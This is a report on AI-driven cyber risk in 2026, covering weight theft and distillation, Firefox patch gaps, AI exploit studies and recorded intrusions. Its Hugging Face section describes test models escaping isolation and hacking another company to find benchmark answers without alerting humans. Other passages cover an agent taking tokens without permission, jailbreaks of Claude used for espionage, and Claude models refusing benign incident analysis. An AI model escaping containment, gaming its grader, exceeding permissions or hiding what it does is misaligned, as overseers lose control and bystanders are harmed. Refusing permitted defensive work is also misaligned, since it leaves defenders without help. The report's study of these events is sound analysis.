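The same level may also protect less than it did in 2024, because RAND defined its levels by what each class of attacker could do. Anthropic reported in September that individuals were sustaining hacking campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Criminal groups using a 2026 model may get past defenses that would have stopped them with their 2024 skills.

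### Known leaks and thefts

The best-known leaks of model weights came through people who already had permission to use them. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In early 2024, an older model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

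Know-how has also leaked through insiders. US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024, accusing him of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview reportedly had access to the service, not the weights.

None of these cases involved an outsider stealing a frontier model's weights. That is only weak evidence that no such theft has occurred, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and a developer that does notice may choose not to disclose it.

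### A stolen model and a distilled one

| | Stolen weights | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The original's in full | Partial, and weakest where safeguards blocked the answers |
| Time needed | Little, once the thief has the weights | Weeks or months to collect answers and train |
| Safeguards | Classifiers and monitoring stay behind, and the thief can remove refusals | Only what the copier adds |
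| Computing power | Enough to run the model | Enough to train a model as well as run it |
| Traces | Possibly none | Thousands to millions of requests in the developer's records |
| New versions | The thief must steal again | The copier can switch to the new model while it has access |

In an April memorandum, Kratsios wrote that distilled models lack the full abilities of the originals but let their makers strip out security measures, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

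If someone had stolen Mythos Preview's weights on the day it was announced, Glasswing's partners would have had only their few weeks of early testing as a head start. Comparable open-weight models took between 163 and 211 days to arrive, depending on the model and skill.

Theft could still put fewer people at risk than distillation. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it private, because publishing the weights would reveal the theft and give the model to its rivals. But the companies accused of distillation have published the weights of many of their models. A hospital worried about ransomware may therefore have more to fear from a weaker distilled copy that any criminal can download than from a stolen model that a state keeps private.

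Distillation's effect on the open-weight lag is harder to estimate. According to Lawfare, Anthropic argued in its June letter that copying would bring Chinese companies to Mythos Preview's level of hacking ability sooner. But followers also catch up without copying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a follower five months behind the leader needs about 35% less computing power to reach the same performance, and one seven months behind needs about 45% less.

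A company with a little over half the leader's computing power could thus match the leader's model in seven months through better algorithms alone, provided it discovers or learns of the same improvements. A company with a quarter of the leader's computing power would need 16 months. If it catches up in seven, it has saved nine months some other way, perhaps through distillation, leaked know-how or better research of its own.

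## Firefox: whether fixes reach users in time

Once attackers can use a capable model without safeguards, a security fix protects only the people who have installed it. Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, is a well-documented example of how long fixes take to reach users. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview early and published its results. Two research groups have since measured how quickly AI models can turn Mozilla's fixes into attacks.

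### From a flaw to a protected user

Mozilla's staff triage each reported flaw by checking that it is real and new and rating how serious it is. An engineer then writes a fix, colleagues review and test it, and Mozilla includes it in a release. Users remain exposed until their browsers download the release and restart.

AI has sped up the search for flaws more than the later steps. Anthropic (2026) launched a programme in October to help defenders of infrastructure and open-source software. It wrote at the time that finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever but that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

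A published fix also helps attackers, because it shows them which part of the program was faulty. Anyone who works out why the code changed has found a flaw that still exists on every machine without the update. This used to be slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of recently patched flaws, notes that the WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft issued the fix. In 2020 the security firm Mandiant found that 16 of 25 patched flaws had taken a month or more to exploit.

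The patch gap is the time between the publication of a security fix and its installation on users' machines. It has two parts:

patch gap = (release − publication of the fix) + (installation − release)

Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see a fix before users can install it. For the Firefox fixes in Anthropic's study, the median time from a fix appearing in the code to its release was 19 days, before any time users took to install it. Microsoft publishes the corrected Windows files and a short notice about each flaw on the same day, so nearly all of its patch gap is installation time.

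Mozilla tries to make its fixes hard to recognise. It describes them in the public code as ordinary improvements, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026). It also restricts access to the bug reports until most users have updated, as *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains. These precautions work best when an expert has to spend time spotting a disguised fix.

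### Mozilla's 423 fixes in one month

Mozilla was not a member of Glasswing and got Mythos Preview through an existing relationship with Anthropic, according to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026). Mozilla's engineers only had to swap the new model into a system they had already built, in which Claude Opus 4.6 searched the code for possible bugs and tested them. The testing removed most false alarms.

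Mozilla announced on 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic unveiled the model, that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) shows how unusual that month was:

| Period | Security fixes shipped per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | About 20 to 30 |
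| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in Firefox in April, about 17 times the usual monthly figure in 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and Mythos Preview found roughly 308, including those fixed in other releases. But the number of fixes had already more than doubled before April, and Mozilla credits its improved search system as well as better models, so the comparison with 2025 does not show how much of the increase was due to Mythos Preview.

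More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla describes working long days to keep up. It averaged 14 fixes a day in April. Across the hundreds of open-source projects that Anthropic tracks, the number of known patches grew by only about three a day between May and November.

Mozilla gave the 180 flaws a high-severity rating because they looked potentially exploitable, usually without building an exploit to check. Firefox also has several layers of protection, so an attacker normally needs more than one flaw to take over a computer. Some of those layers stopped the AI models too. Mozilla's logs showed many attempts by the models to use a route that an earlier redesign had closed.

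TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as writing that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Six months later, Mozilla was still finding many flaws. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them high severity. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn against judging a browser's security by such counts, partly because companies need not list flaws they discover themselves. Still, the April clean-up clearly left many flaws unfixed.

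A large clean-up also creates a risk, because each fix Mozilla publishes may give attackers a clue they can use until users have the update.

### Anthropic's test of recent fixes

Xiao and colleagues gave six Claude models 18 fixes that Mozilla had shipped in February and March 2026 for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs embedded in web pages. The models had no internet access and saw neither Mozilla's private bug reports nor the test that accompanied each fix. For each fix, they first had to trigger the flaw it repaired, then build an exploit that worked on the old version of the engine and failed on the new one.

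The researchers repeated the experiment with 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. This test was harder because the models could not see the original source code.

| Result | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Time until it triggered the first | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
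| Complete exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Complete exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. An attacker who started when Mozilla published the first of the fixes would have had a working exploit 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. The eight Windows exploits cost \$15,700 in total, or about \$2,000 each.

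Autopatch, Microsoft's service for keeping companies' Windows computers up to date, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of these devices received the update.

The results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which fixes to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 and built a complete exploit for one in the lowest category. Microsoft based these ratings on what human experts could do, so an organisation that postpones fixes for low-rated flaws may be taking more risk than it thinks.

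Neither half of the study demonstrated a full attack. The Firefox exploits worked on the engine alone, running without the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to reach a user's files. The Windows flaws all gave full control of the machine, but only to someone who already had an ordinary account on it. Real attackers must also choose targets, reach them and avoid detection, which the study did not test.

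When the study came out in June, most attackers could not use Mythos Preview, and the researchers had switched off the safeguards on the public models they tested. By autumn, attackers could download a model capable of similar work.

### GLM-5.3 against six Firefox releases

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had published about two months earlier, on the complete Firefox browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the experiment, which was meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each Firefox release, the model got some simple tools and only the information that was public on the release date. It had up to 48 hours to make a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

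GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took about 12 hours, and computing cost around \$1,000 per version. After the opening instruction the model worked without help, according to Cornelißen, and it recognised which of Mozilla's changes were security fixes even though Mozilla had described them neutrally.

The \$1,000 cost of an attack excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than \$100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that preparation, though not again for each new release.

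Published fixes alone were also not enough to compromise the most recent versions. For those, the model needed a second flaw that nobody had published, and it found the same one independently in every attempt. Either Mozilla's spring searches missed the flaw or it was added to the code later. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 after Epoch AI reported it. Epoch AI expects the fix to make such attacks considerably harder but has not shown that they would fail. The six successes are therefore good evidence that an open-weight model could compromise Firefox that autumn, but weaker evidence about how much the patch gap helped.

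Epoch AI spent about another \$100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome without success. It does not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger models. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which looked stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, came out five days after the study.

None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 stopped the experiments. That includes Z.ai, which had reportedly planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Ament and colleagues presented the task to the model as a security exercise, but say their activity otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

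Mozilla had already sped up the small updates between major Firefox versions from monthly to about weekly. If it published fixes evenly through the week and shipped each one in the next weekly release, a fix would wait 3.5 days on average, and about 70% of fixes would wait longer than the 48 hours Epoch AI allowed. The wait may be longer in practice, because fixes may first spend time in a test version of the browser. Weekly releases therefore help against an attacker who needs two weeks, but one who needs two days would still have time to act before most fixes reach users.

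Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would shorten the first part of the patch gap but would not help users who are slow to install the update, and the Windows results show that a strong model can learn from a fix without seeing the source code. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google has since discovered an AI framework designed to turn patches into exploits.

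### Hospitals, factories and volunteers

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders. Mozilla pays engineers to work on security and can issue an urgent fix outside its normal schedule. The browser downloads updates in the background, and the user only has to restart it. Anthropic's researchers chose Firefox partly because, if its patch gap is long enough for attackers to exploit, most other software's is too.

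Many organisations do not let software update itself. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that staff may first test a patch to make sure it does not crash anything, and that many patches require them to take a system out of service. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 days in 2024. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) compares this figure with a case described by Hido Cohen, a researcher at the security firm Dream, whose team saw an attacker produce a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public. A company that took the median time to patch that flaw would have remained exposed for more than 42 days after the exploit was produced.

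Half the cases took longer than the median of 43 days. Hospitals and operators of industrial equipment probably account for many of these, although Verizon's overall figure doesn't show how long they took. Xiao and colleagues note that medical devices and industrial control systems often have fixed maintenance periods, guarantees of continuous service, or built-in software that only the supplier can change.

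Some equipment runs software too old to benefit from new fixes. *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, a developer's post on jyn.dev, argues that installing fixes is now harder than producing them, and notes that repairing current software does nothing for a power grid running Windows Server 2012. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of power and water systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Epoch AI's researchers were especially worried about home routers and phones, which often wait weeks or months for updates.

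Fixes for volunteer-run software tend to be delayed earlier, at triage and repair. Open-source maintainers usually keep a newly reported flaw secret until they have a fix, which is called an embargo. In August, someone scanned a security fix proposed by a maintainer of the programming language OCaml ten minutes after it appeared, according to Cornelißen. Anil Madhavapeddy, who works on OCaml, then discovered that his own AI agents could find and exploit the flaw when he told them only roughly what it concerned, so an attacker could have used it well before the public patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes his conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems.

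If attackers need only a rumour of a flaw, they can start before there is a fix to install, and the patch gap understates the danger. Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Mozilla can do that by assigning more engineers. A project maintained by two volunteers in the evenings can speed up much less, and a rushed fix may break the software for everyone who depends on it.

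### How long defenders need

Most published estimates are of how much time defenders *have*. In April, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said they had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expected open Chinese models to have Mythos Preview's abilities within a year and a half, according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026). In June, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, predicted 7 to 10 months, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026).

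Clinton's range was late January to late April 2027. About three months after that prediction, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic said such models had arrived. Even if GLM-5.3 fell somewhat short of Mythos Preview, Stamos's shorter estimate was the better guide for planning repairs.

Recommendations to defenders often start from the same forecasts. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months, on the grounds that China either already has comparable models or will have them in slightly less than a year. That is a reason to hurry, but it does not show that a hospital or a water company could finish in a few months.

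Clinton has also guessed that the difficult period would last about 18 months once open models have this ability. It would end in early March 2028 if counted from early September 2026, when GLM-5.3's weights were public, or in early May 2028 if counted from the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

In his June talk, Clinton predicted an eventual "permanent defender advantage" because software companies will use AI to find and repair flaws before their products reach customers. Mozilla is moving in this direction and planned in May to have AI check each code change as engineers make it. Clinton's argument is plausible for new software from well-funded companies. It applies much less to equipment already installed in hospitals and factories, because the owners would still have to update or replace it.

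There is little evidence for the 18-month forecast. Nobody has measured how long a whole economy takes to repair its software after a change like this, and it is unclear what would mark the end of the hard period. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* predicted in April that within 24 months AI models would find vast numbers of old bugs and chain them into exploits. The two periods end at about the same time, but both forecasts come from the same company, so the second adds little independent support.

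Measured times suggest that no single number fits every case. Mozilla shipped hundreds of fixes within weeks and gets updates to most users quickly. A typical company needs about six weeks to apply an available fix for a single critical flaw. At the pace recorded until November, the open-source maintainers in Anthropic's programme would need nearly four years to clear their backlog.

Attackers could also get a much better model before Clinton's estimated 18 months are up. If the recent lag holds, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would arrive by April 2027, and even the later forecast at jyn.dev is about September 2027. On either date, defenders who needed the full 18 months would still be fixing flaws that GLM-5.3 could exploit.

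## Attacks and intrusions recorded from late 2025 to late 2026

Hackers were using AI agents against real organisations about a year before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. In several recorded cases they relied on weak passwords or known flaws, so they had little need to write new exploits, the skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

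Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude, then stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. It also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

The group bypassed Claude's refusal training by jailbreaking the model. Monitoring worked better, but too late to prevent every break-in. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations. It could not have cut off the group's access to an open-weight model running on the group's own machines.

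Outsiders could not check much of this because, as The Express Tribune pointed out, Anthropic had published a long narrative without the technical data needed to confirm it. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude's speed had peaked at thousands of requests per second. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues known attacks, is more cautious about who was responsible, calling the group a "likely China nexus" actor.

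Others doubted how much the campaign had changed. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) noted that state hackers had the upper hand before they had AI, and China had kept access to American critical infrastructure for years. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, described the campaign as "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful" and thought it looked like an experiment. The figure of 80% to 90% measures how much labour Claude saved. It doesn't rule out that the group could have broken into the same organisations without Claude, more slowly or with more people.

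### An OpenAI model under test breaks into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network over a weekend. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models that the company hosts. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, but the company could not tell which model was responsible.

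Five days later, OpenAI said its own testing had caused the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit writing (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped the isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers.

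The non-profits METR and Redwood Research later investigated the attack. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, they found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to learn how to fool the system that graded them. Some recognised that their testers had not intended an attack, but none alerted a human.

The safeguards that OpenAI applies to released models were mostly absent. The company had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual classifiers to measure the most the models could do. It never intended to release the prototype, so the prototype might never have received those safeguards. Identity checks did not apply because no customer was involved. OpenAI was relying on isolation and internal monitoring. The isolation failed. OpenAI says its security team noticed the unusual activity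 itself, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact.

No outside defender had used the prototype before the attack, so Hugging Face had no time to prepare for it. This complicates any policy of delaying a model's release. A delay can give defenders time, but it also prolongs the period in which the developer tests the model with its safeguards off.

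Other tests had gone wrong. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that attacked a software repository. In an AISI test in July, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an unrelated open-source project, but the maintainers rejected it. AISI now plans to keep these tests offline until its controls are stronger.

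Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI safety researchers have largely treated these events as a crisis of alignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented. On either view, a stricter public release of GPT-5.6 Sol would have made no difference to Hugging Face.

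US lawmakers cited the intrusion when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act a week after Hugging Face's announcement. But the bill requires developers to report only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A similar intrusion during a test would probably be exempt from reporting.

### Why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

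To investigate, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands and exploit code. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). Their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

Hugging Face then ran on its own machines GLM-5.2, a model whose weights Z.ai had published a month earlier. Using the model, Hugging Face took hours instead of the usual days to work out what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched. Running the model privately also kept those credentials inside Hugging Face's network.

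Anthropic's categories for Fable 5 list malware analysis as benign use that the classifiers should allow. The wide safety margin probably caused many of the refusals, and the classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5's return on 1 July may have caused more.

Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts security. It is better evidence that defenders need models they are permitted to use for security work than that they need the most capable ones. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models at hacking, and certainly behind OpenAI's prototype, but it was good enough to read a log. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

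OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme after the intrusion. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have avoided some of the refusals, but it would still have had to send its stolen credentials to an outside provider.

### The August reports from Asia

In August, the Israeli security company Dream described an attack on a government by up to eight AI agents working at once. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agents compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records over four days at the start of July. The operation also spread to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream discovered the operation through an archive of almost 1,400 files that the company found online.

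Dream would not name the government, but a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that it was Taiwan's. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on 13 August without attributing it to any state.

The evidence that China was responsible is weaker than the evidence that the attack took place. It rests on the choice of targets and on the written Chinese in the files, which was Simplified in the operators' messages and Traditional in the stolen data. Only Dream had published an analysis of the archive. Tenable, which sells security software, thought a contractor close to the Chinese state or a patriotic hacker was slightly more likely to be responsible than the state itself. It also considered whether someone had planted the clues.

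"Autonomous" also needs some qualification, because people chose the target, set the goals and assembled the software. According to CyberScoop, Dream itself wrote that such a system takes more work than "just" running a model. Tenable prefers the term "near-autonomous". The system did discard seven of its own false findings, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. That is an improvement on Claude's invented passwords.

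The operators got past the model's refusals. Paganini names the open-source programs that coordinated the agents but not the model, so it is unclear whether any provider could have seen the attack. According to Tenable, the agents exploited weak passwords and badly configured systems, and no single software flaw was behind the campaign. Preventing attackers from using AI to write advanced exploits would therefore probably not have stopped it.

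In another case, researchers named the model. On 30 July, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek to scan for weaknesses. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) reports that the operation breached three organisations. The AI agent did much of the searching, but Tenable reports that the hacker carried out the confirmed data thefts by hand. Unit 42 found the operation because the hacker had accidentally left the agent's files open to the internet.

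Two further reports concern the scale and quality of state-linked hacking:

- The security firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks with the help of cheap open-source AI, according to CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026). The Center for AI Safety writes that they mostly used DeepSeek, which costs little and seldom refuses, though some also used Claude Code and ChatGPT.
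- Bitdefender, another security firm, described a group spying on governments across Central Asia that appeared to write its malware with AI. It had only medium confidence in a link to China and called one of its main signs of AI use inconclusive. Uren still found the case more worrying than the 2025 campaign, because a disciplined group was using AI to become harder to trace.

US officials also warned on 19 August that hackers were using AI-generated code against equipment common in water, energy and chemical plants. Experts told Axios that an Iran-backed group was reasonably likely to be behind those attacks and one that shut a British power plant for four days in July. The US officials did not name the attackers, so the link to Iran was a suspicion. Any role for AI in the attack on the British plant was also only suspected.

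### Black October

Companies and governments disclosed many serious flaws and incidents in a month that security experts named "Black October". The best known was php2shell, a pair of flaws about ten years old in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Lake (2026) reports in *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane* that researchers found the flaws with the help of AI models.

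On 21 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws. On 26 October it added them to its list of flaws that attackers were using, and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to install the fixes. A company that started patching on 21 October and took 43 days, the 2025 median for a critical flaw, would have finished on 3 December.

In the Php2shell case, attackers exploited flaws that AI had helped to find, but CISA's listing does not show that the attackers used AI. Attackers can also exploit a published flaw with older methods. The discovery was partly a success for defenders, since the flaws had existed for ten years and researchers reported them before CISA knew of any attacks.

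Other events that people grouped together that autumn had even less in common. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organisations and approved the steps their AI agents took. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists breaches alongside ordinary technical failures.

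| Event | What happened | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Php2shell | Disclosure of two flaws, then attacks | Helped researchers find the flaws |
| Ransomware, 62 targets | Attacks, not all necessarily successful | Agents did work that people approved |
| OpenAI agent and a cryptocurrency wallet | Agent took nearly worthless test tokens to finish a task | Acted without permission, with no outside attacker |
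| Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | Loss of \$6.34 billion, with hackers suspected | None established |
| Halt to US flights | Faulty router upgrade | None established |

Counting all five as AI attacks would overstate the danger. Adrian Sanabria, who writes for security teams, had seen attackers use AI for fraudulent messages and for parts of real attacks, but had seen no increase in their use of zero-days. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) suggests that opportunistic criminals don't need new flaws while years-old ones still work. Sanabria was writing in mid-September, before php2shell, but that explanation fits what the agents did in Taiwan.

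### Would an open-weight Mythos have been manageable?

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had since crossed the same capability threshold, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert expected more incidents after such a leak, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. He thought events were refuting the forecasts of unprecedented harm from open-weight models.

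In an earlier Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert called the danger to digital infrastructure far more tangible than the hypothetical risks people had raised about GPT-4.

Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October 2026, quotes the warnings it disputes. On 10 April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". Lambert found the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable.

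Some of these claims are easier to refute than others. Anthropic said only what could happen and set no date, so two quiet months are weak evidence against its claim. Wiblin's claim is stronger, but it concerns Mythos in April, and GLM-5.3 arrived in September. By then defenders had been using Mythos Preview for about five months, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws. GLM-5.3 was also probably slightly less capable than Mythos. A quiet September therefore does not show that April would have been quiet, and the defenders' head start may be part of the reason September was.

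Lambert could reply that the head start led to few repairs, since most of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November. If a shortage of flaws had been the main thing holding attackers back, September should have been much worse. Something else may be limiting them, because finding a flaw is only one step in causing harm. Lambert points out that Epoch AI's Firefox exploit still required an attacker to get a victim to visit a malicious page.

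By late October Lambert "largely" stood by the argument but was nervous about it. "Fine" now seemed to Lambert the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and Lambert thought some AI safety researchers deserved more credit for having described a period of instability. On 25 October, in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert and Florian Brand had already asked whether they had been wrong and linked to an update that said the PHP flaws had not caused a disaster yet.

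Other specialists were more alarmed about open-weight models well below Mythos's level. The security researcher Joshua Saxe made this case about one such model in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats", according to Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

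So far, the events of the autumn fit Lambert's "acceleration" better than Wiblin's "disaster", but an acceleration can still do a great deal of damage. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals will use open-weight models to cause billions of dollars of harm. It argues that society need not act before that harm appears, as it would have to if the threat stayed hidden until it was ready to strike. This assumes that people can respond once they see the harm. They can restrict the next release or repair their systems faster, but they can't recall weights that criminals already have.

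### What the lack of a visible catastrophe shows

Whether people see the harm, and can connect it to a model, depends on how attacks come to light:

| Event | Model | Safeguards | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Closed (Claude) | Refusals failed, monitoring and bans worked late | Anthropic's usage records |
| Hugging Face | Closed and under test | Refusals reduced, classifiers off, isolation failed | Hugging Face's monitoring, then OpenAI's admission |
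| Taiwan | Not publicly identified | Refusals failed | The attackers' files, found online |
| Scanning of 460 targets | Open-weight (DeepSeek), possibly through a hosted service | None known to have stopped it | The hacker's exposed files |
| Ransomware, 62 targets | Not publicly identified | Human approval served the attackers | The attackers' exposed systems |

In three of the five cases, researchers learned of the AI agents because the attackers had left their own material exposed. More careful attackers would not appear in the table. Closed models are probably overrepresented too, because their developers can search usage records and publish what they find. Such records can yield a lot. The threat catalogue Malpedia, for example, tags a single Anthropic report from September 2026 with 37 group codes.

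Developers have no records of how private copies of open-weight models are used. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them. If so, developers' reports miss much of the most serious use. Security firms report on attacks that developers miss, but they have an interest in alarming customers. Tenable's report, for example, recommends the company's own products.

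Victims can seldom tell what kind of model was used in an attack. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the intrusion and strong AI engineers, but could not tell whether the intruder was a jailbroken closed model or an open-weight one. It found out only because OpenAI came forward.

A simple calculation shows what silence about GLM-5.3 can establish. Suppose that victims discover 60% of serious attacks within two months, and that investigators can name the model in 20% of those cases. They would then attribute 12% of attacks. If the cases are independent, the chance that nobody attributes any of *n* attacks is 0.88^*n*:

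| Serious attacks using the model | Chance of no public attribution |
|---|---|
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.2% |

On these invented figures, silence would be strong evidence that there were not 50 attacks, but almost no evidence that there were not five. If investigators could name the model in only 5% of the cases they discover, there would be a 54% chance of silence even after 20 attacks. Real cases are also not independent. A group that hides one attack well will probably hide the next, which makes silence even more likely.

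A ransomware attack that shut hospitals across several countries in September would have been noticed, whichever model the criminals used. No such attack occurred, which is fair evidence against the most alarming short-term forecasts. It is much weaker evidence about espionage, where a successful intruder may stay hidden for years, or about criminals who had downloaded GLM-5.3 and were still preparing an attack.

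## Proposals to lengthen or use the lead time

Governments and developers can lengthen lead time by delaying attackers' access to a capability or by giving defenders access sooner. They can also help defenders finish their repairs in the time they have. By early December 2026 there were proposals of each kind, but most measures in force were voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws or real enforcement in the next eleven weeks.

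### What existing laws require

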